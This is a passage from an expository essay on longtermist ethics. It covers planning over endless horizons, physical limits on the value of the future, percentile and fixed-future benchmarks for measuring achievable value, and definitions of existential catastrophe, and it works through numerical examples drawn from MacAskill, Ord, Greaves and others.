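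The chance of a catastrophe is a better reason to give later benefits less weight. If there is a 1% chance each year that humanity will die out, a benefit planned for 100 years from now has only about a 37% chance of reaching anyone. Discounting for this risk doesn't imply that later people matter less. But planners have to use the actual risk, which may be too small to guarantee a best plan.

### Comparing running totals

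In the 1960s, Gale, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and others developed ways to compare endless plans without discounting. The overtaking criterion ranks one stream of value above another if its running total is higher from some point on. Suppose a country can enjoy 10 units a year forever, or invest heavily and enjoy 3 a year for ten years and then 12 a year forever. After ten years, investing is 70 units behind. It then gains 2 a year, so its total is higher from year 46 on. By this criterion the country should invest, though not if future value is discounted at 3% a year.

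A plan is optimal under this criterion if its running total eventually stays at least level with that of any other available plan. Definitions differ over whether a gap that shrinks towards zero counts as level. A plan is maximal if no other plan overtakes it. Suppose there are only two plans, one that yields 3 every year and one that yields 4 in the first year and then alternates between 1 and 5. The running totals are 3, 6, 9, 12 for the first and 4, 5, 10, 11 for the second, and the lead changes every year. Neither plan overtakes the other, so both are maximal and neither is optimal.

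Gale proved that optimal plans exist for a range of productive economies with diminishing returns. But there is no optimal plan for eating the cake, or even a maximal one. For example, suppose a share of c is worth c/(1+c), and the plan is to eat half the cake, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on. The first two shares are worth 1/3 and 1/5, or about 0.533 together. Replacing them with two shares of 3/8 raises this to about 0.545 without changing the rest of the plan, so the new plan overtakes the old one. Any plan for eating some of the cake must include two unequal shares, because an endless series of equal shares would need more than one cake. Evening out those two shares always produces a better plan.

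### Agreeing on how to begin

Peter Hammond and James Mirrlees offered an alternative in *Agreeable Plans* (1973). People who disagree about how far ahead to plan might still agree on what to do first. There is usually a best plan for any finite horizon, meaning the last date that counts. Suppose people follow some other plan for a fixed opening period, then do as well as possible until the horizon. That plan is agreeable if, however long the opening period, their loss compared with the best plan for that horizon shrinks to zero as the horizon moves further away.

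This is useful when the best plans for distant horizons all begin in nearly the same way, as they do in many models of economic growth. Someone planning for the next thousand years and someone planning for the next ten thousand could then agree on how much to save this decade.

For the cake, though, the only agreeable plan is to eat nothing. Suppose the horizon is 1,000 periods and eating a share c in one period is worth c/(1+c). Eating nothing for the first ten periods and then splitting the cake equally over the rest lowers the total only from about 0.99900 to 0.99899. Eating half the cake at once lowers it much more. That half gives 1/3, and the other half can add no more than 1/2, so the loss approaches a sixth of the supremum as the horizon gets further away. Waiting for any fixed number of periods reduces the total by almost nothing if the horizon is distant enough, but waiting forever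 makes the total zero. Anyone who begins with an agreeable plan may still need to decide when to abandon it.

### A civilisation that gains by waiting

Charities can face a practical version of this problem. Landesman (1995), in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, described the dilemma of altruists who always have a better option but never a best one. *The philanthropist's paradox*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a fund that doubles every 50 years. It can do 16 times as much good in 200 years as it can now, but if its executors always wait for it to grow, it never helps anyone. They would have a reason to stop waiting if the fund became big enough to solve all the world's problems, or if the universe were going to end, since there would then be a last useful date for spending the money. A civilisation deciding when to use its energy and matter might also face such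 a date, and could then plan backwards from it.

If there is no such date, the civilisation can still avoid the wine owner's mistake by using part of its resources as it goes. Suppose it starts with 100 units, whatever it hasn't used doubles every century, and value is proportional to the amount used. If it uses half of what it has after each doubling, it gets 100 units of value every century forever. If it uses a quarter, it gets only 50 in the first century, but after four centuries its total is about 406 instead of 400, and it stays ahead from then on. Using a tenth overtakes using a quarter in the eighth century. Any smaller share above zero eventually gives a higher total, so no share is best, and the limit of these ever better plans is to use nothing.

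A constant risk of destruction need not change the argument for waiting. With a 10% chance of destruction each century, waiting another century still multiplies the expected value of the resources by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. But a civilisation that always waited would almost certainly be destroyed before it used anything. One that used even a tenth of its resources each century would have benefited from them before then, which is a good reason to prefer using a fixed share each century to saving everything for one distant date.

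The civilisation would still have to keep to its plan, even though its leaders could correctly point out in any century that using a little less now would do more good in the long run. *The philanthropist's paradox* suggests that donors could legally commit themselves to spending the money on a set date, although they might regret this when the date came. A civilisation would need a commitment that survived many changes of government, but it wouldn't have to be as reliable as Eve's. If its leaders failed to use its resources in one century, they would lose only that century's benefits, and their successors could return to the plan.

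## Does physics set an upper limit on the value of the future?

The civilisation that doubled its resources every century had no best plan because the doubling never ended. In our universe, the doubling would have to end fairly soon. If the civilisation began with one kilogram of usable matter, then after 14,200 years it would need more than the mass of the Milky Way, which is about 3 × 10⁴² kilograms. It could not gather that much matter from the galaxy in time, because even light takes about 100,000 years to cross it.

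*What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim 2021) makes a similar point about economic growth. At 2% a year, the world economy would grow by a factor of 10⁸⁶⁰ in 100,000 years. Suppose instead that people could immediately turn the Milky Way's entire mass into human beings who needed no food or air, and that each produced as much every year as the whole world does now. Over the same 100,000 years, that would still be a return of only about 0.1% a year on everything humanity could invest today.

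A limit on growth does not by itself limit value, since people might keep finding better uses for the same matter. Sandberg and Manheim therefore argue for the stronger claim that the value our decisions can create is finite, because matter, information and time are all limited. If these limits leave only finitely many achievable futures, one of them may be best even if there is no best possible world.

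### Matter, information and time

The expansion of space limits how much matter we could ever reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how far anything that leaves Earth now could ever travel. On the standard cosmological model, the expansion is accelerating, and distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years. If they did so from today, light leaving Earth now would cover about 8.7 billion light years in the first 12 billion years, measured by where galaxies are now. In each later period of 12 billion years, it would cover half the distance it covered in the one before. The total would approach 17.3 billion light years but never exceed it.

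Ord's fuller calculation gives 16.5 billion light years. The region within that distance, which he calls the affectable universe, contains less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that its 20 billion galaxies contain 10²² stars. Light approaches the edge of this region but never reaches it, so the distance it covers has a supremum but no maximum. The number of galaxies it can reach does have a maximum, because it is a whole number below a fixed limit.

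A region of finite size and energy can hold only a limited amount of information because it has only finitely many distinguishable states. Storing more information in the same space takes more energy, and with enough energy the region would collapse into a black hole. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the reachable universe could store at most about 8.3 × 10¹²¹ bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible states, so N bits have 2^N states.

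The limit on time comes from the universe running down. Sandberg and Manheim expect ordinary matter to decay and black holes to evaporate, leaving isolated particles that drift apart. Accelerating expansion also produces a faint radiation that keeps the temperature above absolute zero. Correcting errors in a computation therefore always uses some energy, so a finite supply eventually runs out. This rules out the physicist Freeman Dyson's proposal that a civilisation could last forever on a fixed supply of energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods as the universe cooled.

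### From finitely many futures to a best one

If the reachable universe can be in only finitely many states and can change state only finitely many times, it has only finitely many possible histories. For example, a system of 3 bits has 8 possible states, so over four steps it has at most 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 possible histories. The number for the reachable universe is vastly larger but still finite. So if the ordering of futures by value is complete and transitive, there is a best achievable future.

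The argument depends on all three limits. Without the limit on time, a civilisation with a fixed amount of matter could repeat one happy century forever, and its total happiness would grow without end. The cake problem also had no best plan, even though the resource was finite, because the cake could last forever in smaller and smaller shares. If every useful process takes at least some minimum amount of energy, the shares can't keep shrinking.

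Physics may be continuous, in which case two futures could differ in ways that nobody could ever detect. If those differences mattered, there could still be infinitely many levels of value. It is hard to see why they would matter, and even if they did, there might be a best future. A quantum system with finitely many distinguishable states can be in infinitely many blends of them, but the blends form a compact set. If value varies continuously across this set, some blend is at least as good as all the others.

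Ord (2024), in *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes*, derives a different kind of limit from the theory of computation. He starts from the widely held assumption that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can compute anything a physical device can. No Turing machine can work out, for every Turing machine, whether that machine will eventually stop.

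The Busy Beaver function gives the longest time that a Turing machine with n states can run before stopping, if it starts with a blank memory. Its first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, and it eventually outgrows every function that a Turing machine can compute. If some measurable quantity grew even faster, we could use it to learn how long to wait before concluding that a machine would never stop. So if Ord's assumption is right, there is no such quantity. He derives similar limits on how quickly or slowly a quantity can approach a finite value without reaching it.

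These limits don't guarantee a best future, because they allow value to rise forever through 1, 2, 3 and so on, or to approach 1 without reaching it, through 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. But Ord adds that the space of possibilities in the affectable universe may be finite. In that case, no measurable quantity could grow arbitrarily large, or get arbitrarily close to a limit without reaching it. Even steady growth would have to stop, just as a 3-bit counter runs out of new numbers after eight. If value depended only on such quantities, both series would be impossible. Ord doesn't claim to have shown that the possibilities are finite, so his paper supports the existence of a best future only if the physical argument for finitely many states is right.

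### People who value something infinitely

Someone might accept this physics and still say that one human life is worth more than any number of bananas. Sandberg and Manheim reply that a finite number can represent this preference, because the universe can hold only a finite number of bananas. The Milky Way, for example, has enough mass for about 2 × 10⁴³. If a life is worth slightly more than that many bananas, it is worth more than any pile the galaxy could contain.

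The method also works for a longer list of priorities. Suppose there can be at most nine units each of goods A, B and C, and any amount of A matters more than all the B and C there could be, while any amount of B matters more than all the C. We can give each unit of A a value of 100, each unit of B 10 and each unit of C 1. One unit of A then beats nine of B and nine of C, by 100 to 99. With at most M units of each good, the values are (M + 1)², M + 1 and 1. (Sandberg and Manheim print M² + 1 for the top good, which is slightly too low. With M = 9 it gives 82, which loses to 99.)

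This works for choices between certain outcomes, but not for gambles. A 50% chance of one unit of A has an expected value of 50, so it ranks below a guaranteed value of 99. Someone who gives A absolute priority would take the gamble, however small the chance. Raising A's value doesn't solve this, because for any finite value, a small enough chance of A will still rank below the guaranteed 99.

Sandberg and Manheim therefore argue that some probabilities are too small to count. They imagine Robert, who gives up a guaranteed dollar for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of $100 billion. If the money arrived, bank statements and newspaper reports might favour a real win by 10⁵⁰ to 1, but Robert should still conclude that it was almost certainly an error or a fraud. They find it absurd for him to gamble on a prize he could never believe he had won. They suggest ignoring any outcome so improbable that no physically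 possible evidence could convince a rational person that it had happened.

This is the weakest part of their case. Robert wants the money rather than proof that he has it, and people often care about things they can never check, such as how their great-grandchildren's lives go. A minimum probability would make finite values workable for gambles too, but we can get that minimum from physics only if we should ignore whatever we could never confirm.

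### What if the physics is wrong?

The universe as a whole may well be infinite, but this barely weakens the argument, which is only about what we can affect. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, conclude that most methods for comparing infinite worlds let us ignore whatever our choices can't predictably change. On some versions of the standard cosmological model, random fluctuations would keep producing brains forever after the universe had run down. Tarsney and Wilkinson apply their conclusion even to these brains, since our actions might affect which ones appear, but we have no idea how.

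The problem would be more serious if we could predictably affect infinitely many things. Tarsney and Wilkinson mention speculative theories on which our descendants could create new universes or carry out infinitely many computations in a finite time. Anything that helps humanity survive this century would then also raise the chance of an infinitely valuable future. A less exotic possibility is that the expansion of space stops accelerating. Ord warns that the standard model of cosmology "is not settled science" and that his limits may not hold if something very different replaces it. But Sandberg and Manheim point out that unlimited matter would not be enough, because the prediction that matter will decay would also have to be wrong.

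They also argue that new physics has tended to add limits instead of removing them, as relativity did with the speed of light. But past revisions in cosmology give reason to doubt any particular figure. Moorhouse and MacAskill recall that around the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Experts still disagree, though by less. Sandberg and Manheim put the edge of the reachable universe 14.5 billion light years away, which would make its volume about a third smaller than Ord's figure implies.

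Even a small chance that the physics behind the limit is wrong has a large effect on expected value. One commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post about *The Upper Limit of Value* put the chance that physics allows infinities at more than 0.1%. If value has no upper limit, even that chance makes the expected value of the best achievable future infinite. Ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't avoid this result, because 0.1% is not tiny. Sandberg and Manheim concede that any probability of their being wrong leads to an infinite expectation.

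They reply that people need not follow expected value here. Someone who accepts many favourable gambles will probably gain overall, but nobody can repeat this gamble, because there is only one set of physical laws. That is a reasonable defence of refusing to stake everything on unknown physics, but the expected value is still infinite.

The same problem can arise even if we are sure that the future is finite. Tarsney (2019) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that some gambles have an infinite expectation although every possible prize is finite. One example is the lottery that gave Jove world 2 with probability 1/2, world 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. Our probabilities for the value of the best achievable future could follow the same pattern. To rule this out, we would need to be certain of some particular bound, or at least give high values much lower probabilities.

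### What a benchmark needs

The physical argument makes it likely that the achievable future is finite. It gives only a rough idea of where the bound lies, and it can't justify being certain of any bound.

A best achievable future exists if there are finitely many achievable futures and all of them are comparable in value. Nobody has to know which one is best, just as someone will be the tallest person ever to live even if nobody finds out who.

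Scoring other futures as fractions of the best one also requires an estimate of the best one's value, and an upper bound may be a poor substitute. If the best future is worth 7 and we know only that no future is worth more than 100, using 100 as the benchmark gives the best future a score of only 7%. The limit on information can't serve as the benchmark, because it restricts the number of possible futures rather than their value. The figure of 20 billion galaxies is more useful, but only to someone who already has a view about the best use of a galaxy.

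How we handle uncertainty about physics determines whether we must be certain that value is bounded to use the best achievable future as a benchmark. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that the best achievable future is worth 100 and a 0.1% chance that achievable value is infinite, and we expect a future worth 50 either way. If we divide 50 by the expected value of the best future, which is infinite, we get zero. We could instead calculate the fraction under each theory and average the results, which gives 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0, or just under a half. This second method doesn't require certainty that value is bounded, but it counts achieving half of a small potential as much as achieving half of an enormous one.

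MacAskill's benchmark, the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, could be infinitely good even though it ignores the most extreme possibilities. This would happen if there were a 0.1% chance that physics allows infinite value and humanity would then have a better than 10% chance of achieving it, because infinitely good futures would make up more than the top 0.01% of the distribution. MacAskill defines the percentile from a perspective "much better informed than ours", which would solve this problem if that perspective included knowing that the laws of physics rule out infinite value.

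## Measuring the fraction of achievable value

Someone who says that a future achieves a tenth of humanity's potential is using a scale with two fixed points, extinction at 0 and a benchmark future at 1. If v is a value function, the fraction of value that a future X achieves is:

(v(X) − v(extinction)) / (v(benchmark) − v(extinction))

Suppose v assigns 20 to extinction, 45 to X and 120 to the benchmark. Then X achieves (45 − 20)/(120 − 20) = 25/100, or a quarter of the benchmark's gain over extinction. If we triple all three values and add 7, they become 67, 142 and 367, and X achieves 75/300, which is still a quarter. So people whose value functions differ only in their zero point and unit agree on the fraction if they use the same benchmark.

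They also have to agree on how much value there would be if humanity went extinct. In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill and Philip Trammell consider the possibility that aliens would use the resources that humanity left unused. Suppose the benchmark is worth 100, a human future is worth 10, and aliens would have produced 5 with the same resources. Compared with extinction, humanity adds 5 in that future and would add 95 at the benchmark, so the fraction is about 5% instead of 10%.

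The fraction is also the probability p that Moorhouse and MacAskill use to define the value of a future X. They choose p so that a gamble with probability p of the benchmark, and otherwise extinction, is exactly as good as getting X for certain. The gamble is worth p × v(benchmark) + (1 − p) × v(extinction). Setting this equal to v(X) and solving for p gives the formula above. If extinction has value 20, X has value 45 and the benchmark has value 120, a gamble with a quarter chance of the benchmark is worth 0.25 × 120 + 0.75 × 20 = 45, the same as X.

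If a future X is better than the benchmark or worse than extinction, the gamble used to value it must include X as an outcome. If the benchmark for certain is as good as a 50% chance of X and a 50% chance of extinction, X is worth 2. If extinction for certain is as good as a 50% chance of X and a 50% chance of the benchmark, X is worth −1.

A future with a low score might still be wonderful to live in. If a future is worth 0.4, though, a gamble with a 60% chance of the benchmark and a 40% chance of extinction would be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that someone could hope for such a gamble and still think it wrong to take it, because it may be wrong to take large risks on other people's behalf.

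The definition assumes that there is always some probability at which the gamble and the certain future are equally good. Decision theorists call this assumption continuity. It fails if any chance of the benchmark, however small, is better than X for certain.

### Benchmarks that are too good

If value has no upper limit, we can always choose a better benchmark, and the score of any future of finite value falls towards 0 as the benchmark's value grows without limit. A future worth 50 scores 5% against a benchmark worth 1,000 and 0.005% against one worth a million. A future worth 5 always scores a tenth as much as the future worth 50, but both scores become too small to be of much use.

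Against an infinitely good benchmark, both futures score 0, so the score can't distinguish them. Another infinitely good future would score infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined in ordinary arithmetic. The gamble between extinction and an infinitely good future doesn't give a usable score either. Any chance above zero of the infinitely good future makes the gamble infinitely better than a future worth 50, while at zero chance the gamble is certain extinction, which is worse. No probability makes the two equally good, so continuity fails.

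Even a finite maximum can be a bad benchmark if reaching it is extremely unlikely. Suppose people believe that the best possible future is worth 100 and that they are heading for one worth 50. Then they discover a one in a trillion chance of a future worth 500. They now expect to achieve 10% of the maximum instead of 50%, though their prospects are very slightly better than they had thought.

### Comparing survival with flourishing

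The benchmark strongly affects MacAskill's comparison of two ways to improve the future. He defines S (Surviving) as the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, and F (Flourishing) as the average fraction of value that humanity achieves if it survives. Futures in which it doesn't survive count as 0, so the expected fraction is S × F. With S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, this is 0.08.

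MacAskill compares how much we would gain by completely solving each problem. Raising S to 1 would increase the expected fraction from 0.08 to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Raising F to 1 would increase it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. The general formula for this ratio is S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F). MacAskill's other examples are also correct. The ratio is 361 for S = 0.95 and F = 0.05, and 9,801 for S = 0.99 and F = 0.01. (When Forethought's supplement gives the gains from reducing each loss by 1%, both gains for the last pair are a hundred times too large, but this doesn't affect their ratio.)

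To see how the benchmark affects these figures, suppose it is worth 100 units, so that the average future in which humanity survives is worth 10. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe gains 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, and bringing every surviving future up to the benchmark gains 0.8 × 90 = 72. If we choose a benchmark worth 200 instead, eliminating the risk still gains 2 units, but reaching the benchmark gains 0.8 × 190 = 152, so the ratio of the second gain to the first rises from 36 to 76. With a benchmark worth 1,000, the ratio is 396, and it grows without limit as the benchmark does, even though the world and what anyone can do to improve it stay the same.

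The figure of 36 still correctly compares removing the risk with reaching one particular benchmark. But nobody can bring every surviving future up to the benchmark, and the higher we set it, the smaller the share of the distance any real effort will cover. Suppose a campaign would make surviving futures better by 0.9 units on average. It does the same amount of good whichever benchmark we use. With a benchmark of 100, it removes 1% of the shortfall of 90, and 1% of 72 is 0.72 units. With a benchmark of 200, it removes about 0.47% of the shortfall of 190, and 0.47% of 152 is again about 0.72 units.

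An argument from the size of the problem must also estimate its tractability, using the same benchmark. MacAskill and Trammell guess that the problem of not flourishing is about 100 times as large as the problem of not surviving, 10 to 100 times as neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable. They also rely on a rule of thumb that tractability varies less than size and neglectedness do, but that can't hold for every choice of benchmark. If a better benchmark makes the problem a thousand times larger, the share of it that a given effort can solve must become a thousand times smaller.

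Comparisons in percentage points also depend on the benchmark. MacAskill and Trammell calculate that raising F by one point does 8 times as much good as raising S by one point. If the benchmark is twice as good, the figure becomes 16, because each point of F then represents twice as much value.

### Differences in value need no maximum

We can avoid these problems by comparing what particular actions would achieve. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a formula for this, in which a future after an existential catastrophe has a value of 0. To compare an action with a baseline, such as wasting the same time or money, we add two amounts:

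- the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the expected value of surviving under the baseline
- the new chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the change in the expected value of surviving

The essay's main example is a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Suppose that surviving without this government is worth 100 units and extinction is worth zero. The lower risk gains 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit and the worse future loses 5, so forming the government is worse by 4 units. The result is the same whether the best achievable future is worth 101 units or a trillion, or if there is no best future. The calculation requires a value for catastrophe and finite expected values, but not a maximum value.

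MacAskill and Trammell's definition of survival, by contrast, depends on the benchmark. They count a future as near zero if its value differs from zero by at most 0.1% of the benchmark's value, and humanity survives if nothing happens this century that essentially guarantees such a future. A civilisation stuck forever at 5 units has therefore survived if the benchmark is worth 100 units, but not if it is worth 10,000.

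This has a strange result if value grows in proportion to resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that an ideal society spread across the Milky Way would then achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future. Anything this century that guaranteed humanity would never leave the galaxy would count as a failure to survive, however happy everyone was. MacAskill and Trammell admit that their division between survival and flourishing has problems, and say they could not think of a better one.

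Their comparison also depends on whether the worlds we save are typical. In one of their examples, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The average risk is 20% and the average F is 10%, as in MacAskill's main example. But 95% of the catastrophes we could prevent would happen in the badly run world, so the futures we saved would have an average value of only 1.9% of the benchmark. Eliminating the risk would then gain 0.2 × 1.9%, or about 0.4% of the benchmark's value, instead of 2%. This is a better reason than a high benchmark to think survival matters less than it seems, because it applies whatever benchmark we use.

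### A benchmark at the 99.99th percentile

Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid the need for a maximum by setting their benchmark at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If there were 10,000 equally likely futures with different values, the benchmark would be the second best. They call a future near-best, or a eutopia, if it has more than 90% of the benchmark's value, and mostly great if it has more than 50%. Unlike a satisficer's threshold, neither marks a point at which it is all right to stop. Going from 10% to 20% of the benchmark's value is as much of an improvement as going from 45% to 55%, or from 90% to 100%.

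A future can also score more than 1, as MacAskill acknowledges. Under Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, every future at or above the percentile is a best feasible future and has a value of 1. This is a little loose, because some of those futures could be far better than others. It is clearer to give a value of 1 only to futures exactly at the percentile and let better ones score more.

The 99.99th percentile is the lowest value that the future has at most a 0.01% chance of exceeding. It can exist even when there is no maximum value. Suppose the future will be worth 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. The chance of a value above 13 is 1 in 8,192, and the chance of a value above 14 is 1 in 16,384, so the 99.99th percentile is 14. Any countably additive probability distribution over finite values has such a percentile, but the fair lottery that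 Jove wanted would not have one.

The percentile can exist even if the expected value is infinite. If the possible values are 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the same probabilities as before, the 99.99th percentile is 2¹⁴, or 16,384. We can give each future a score, but the average score is infinite. F would then be infinite too, and we couldn't calculate an equivalent of the ratio of 36. A percentile can therefore replace a missing maximum, but MacAskill's comparison also requires a finite average.

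A percentile has the advantage that extremely unlikely futures hardly affect it. Discovering a one in a trillion chance of a future worth 500 would make almost no difference. But a percentile depends on whose probabilities we use. Moorhouse and MacAskill choose a well-informed perspective that excludes knowledge of how chaotic processes will turn out. This exclusion is necessary because someone who knew exactly what would happen would give the actual future a probability of 1. That future would then be at every percentile and would score 100%, however bad it was.

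A percentile can also change suddenly when the probabilities change slightly. Suppose humanity is almost certain to get a future worth 1 but has a 0.005% chance of one worth 100. The 99.99th percentile is 1, so the likely future scores 100%. If the chance of the better future rises to 0.02%, the percentile becomes 100 and the likely future's score falls to 1%, even though humanity's prospects have improved slightly.

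### How much the number of nines matters

The choice of the 99.99th percentile over the 99.9th or the 99.999th is arbitrary. How much the choice matters depends on how value is distributed among very good futures. It is simplest to consider only futures in which humanity survives.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the possibility that the value of the future is a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. One bad factor could then ruin an otherwise excellent future. In their example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.021. They compare this with a person whose life is going well in every way except that they have severe depression or chronic pain.

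In the version with five factors, the factors are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected value is (1/2)^5, or about 0.03. The supremum is 1, which no future reaches because no factor is exactly 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the best feasible value as 0.48, but this is the 99.9th percentile, and their definition requires the 99.99th, which is about 0.64.

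| Benchmark | Value | Average score | Share of futures that are mostly great | Ratio of losses if S = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supremum | 1 | 3.1% | 0.08% | 124 |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 4.9% | 0.6% | 78 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 6.5% | 1.6% | 57 |

The average score and the ratio of losses change by about a factor of two, which is tolerable for such rough estimates, but the share of mostly great futures changes by a factor of about 20. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if it makes mostly great futures very unlikely, and give a probability below 1% as an example. This model would be fussy with their official percentile but not with the one they used in their calculation.

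Carl Shulman commented on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of their essay. He argues that if the future's value is a product of many factors, it will probably still be very low after we improve one of them, and that preventing a catastrophe in a world that would otherwise get things right could do far more good. MacAskill replies that this depends on the number of factors. In the five-factor model, raising one factor to 1 doubles the expected value from about 3% to 6% of the supremum. With a hundred factors, the expected value would also double, but to less than one part in 10²⁹ of the supremum. This is another reason, besides the ratio of losses, to think that the distance to the benchmark is a poor guide to how much good we can do.

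Moorhouse adds that people could improve the future by making the factors more correlated, without improving any of them on average. If all five factors always had the same value, the expected value would rise more than fivefold, from 1/32 to 1/6. But the 99.99th percentile would also rise, from 0.64 to almost 1. If we recalculated the benchmark after this change, the average score would rise only from 4.9% to 17%. If we kept the old benchmark, it would rise to 26%, which correctly matches the fivefold increase in expected value.

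The product model limits how much the number of nines can matter, because no future can be worth more than 1. A distribution with a fatter tail has no such limit. Under a Pareto distribution with index 1, for example, the chance that a future is worth more than b is 1/b, for any b above 1. The 99.9th percentile is then 1,000, the 99.99th is 10,000 and the 99.999th is 100,000, so each extra nine makes the benchmark ten times as good. A future worth 1,000 could score 100%, 10% or 1%, depending on which of these percentiles is the benchmark.

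This distribution has an infinite average, but if physics caps the value of the future at a billion, the average is about 22. With this cap and an S of 0.8, the choice of percentile changes the ratio of losses about a hundredfold, from about 180 with the 99.9th percentile to 1,840 with the 99.99th and 18,400 with the 99.999th.

It is hard to say how fat the tail is. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations have fat tails. They also cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But none of this is direct evidence about whole futures. With a tail index of 2 instead of 1, each extra nine would multiply the benchmark by only about 3.2.

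The Pareto distribution also shows that recalculating the percentile after an action can hide the action's benefit. Moorhouse and MacAskill take the percentile over all futures, including those in which humanity dies out. With an 80% chance of survival, the 99.99th percentile is then 8,000, because the chance of exceeding it is 0.8/8,000. If we eliminated the risk of extinction, the expected value would rise by a quarter, but the percentile would also rise by a quarter, to 10,000, so the expected fraction would not change. In a footnote, MacAskill and Trammell sensibly recommend keeping the benchmark fixed in such comparisons.

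Infinitely good futures make the average score infinite even when they are too unlikely to make the percentile benchmark infinite. If their chance is 0.009%, for example, a benchmark at the 99.99th percentile may be finite, but one at the 99.999th would be infinite.

### Lost potential and lost expected value

A similar choice arises in defining an existential catastrophe, which is roughly an event that ruins humanity's long-term future. Bostrom's definition covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. To apply this definition, we need to know how to measure potential.

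In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers measuring humanity's potential by the value of the best future still possible. This requires a maximum, or at least a finite supremum. Suppose the possible futures are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a disaster makes each of them a hundredth as good, so they are now worth 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. Value has no upper limit before or after the disaster, so there is never a best future. By this measure, we can't say that humanity's potential has fallen, even though every future is 99% worse.

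Greaves rejects this measure for reasons that would apply even if there were a best future. Hardly anything becomes strictly impossible, since even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could restore humanity down to the last atom. She also imagines a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown and otherwise lasts until humanity dies out. The best possible future is as good as it was before the dictators took over, but a definition of existential catastrophe should clearly include the takeover.

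In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) use a similar case against Bostrom's definition. If we call such a takeover an existential catastrophe and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. If we don't, we leave out something we should try just as hard to avoid. They propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

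Suppose humanity has an even chance of a future worth 100 or a tyranny worth 0.1, so the expected value is about 50. If a dictator then takes over and the chance of the better future falls to 1%, the expected value falls to about 1.1, a loss of 98%. If escape later becomes impossible, it falls to 0.1, a loss of 91% of what was left. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count both events as existential catastrophes. If humanity escaped instead, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call this an existential eucatastrophe, an event that greatly increases expected value.

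A percentile would be a bad measure of potential in this example. The 99.99th percentile is 100 both before and after the takeover, because the better future still has a 1% chance, and the percentile would fall only if that chance dropped below 0.01%. A percentile that works well enough as a unit can therefore fail to reflect an enormous loss.

Greaves also favours expected value, and defines the fraction more exactly. She divides the loss an event causes by the difference between humanity's expected value before the event and its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct. This is the fraction formula with humanity's current prospects as the benchmark. An event is an existential catastrophe if the fraction is large, perhaps 50% or 90%. The definition doesn't require a best future or a special zero point.

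A definition based on expected value does need the expectation to be finite. Suppose humanity's prospects are like the lottery with values 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a disaster makes every possible future a hundredth as good. The expected value is infinite before and after, so the size of the loss is undefined. Still, a definition based on the best possible future fails whenever value has no upper limit, while one based on expected value fails only if the probabilities of extreme values don't shrink fast enough, or if some possible future is infinitely good.

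A small chance of an enormously valuable future can dominate an expected value even when that expected value is finite. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one participant doubted that losing such a chance would be a catastrophe. Another replied that this is what Bostrom has in mind, since humanity has a small chance of colonising the galaxy and much of the expected value comes from that chance. The reply is convincing if the chance is a few per cent, but less convincing for a one in a million chance of a future worth a billion, which would add 1,000 to the expected value. If everything else added 10, losing that chance would count as an existential catastrophe even though humanity's likely future was unchanged.

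Greaves also considers measuring potential by how well things would go, on average, if humanity followed the best possible course of action. This works only if there is a best course, and the owner of the ever-improving wine had none. Greaves objects that the measure would also exclude some of the worst cases, such as a permanent dictatorship, which is a disaster partly because we don't expect people living under it to follow the best course.

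Defining an existential catastrophe only by how much value an event actually destroys would avoid both maxima and expectations. Greaves points out that helping someone across the road could then be an existential catastrophe, if it changed who was born and so led to a permanent tyranny a century later. She thinks this result is strange but may be acceptable. Expected value is more useful for deciding what to prevent, because nobody could have foreseen the tyranny.

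### Using a fixed future as the unit

The simplest way to avoid needing a maximum is to describe a particular future and use it as the unit. One candidate is what Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like. War and environmental destruction have ended, and there is very little animal suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this future to test moral views, but it could also be given a value of 1 on a scale where extinction is 0. Another future would then be worth 5 if a one in five chance of it, with extinction otherwise, were exactly as good as utopia for certain.

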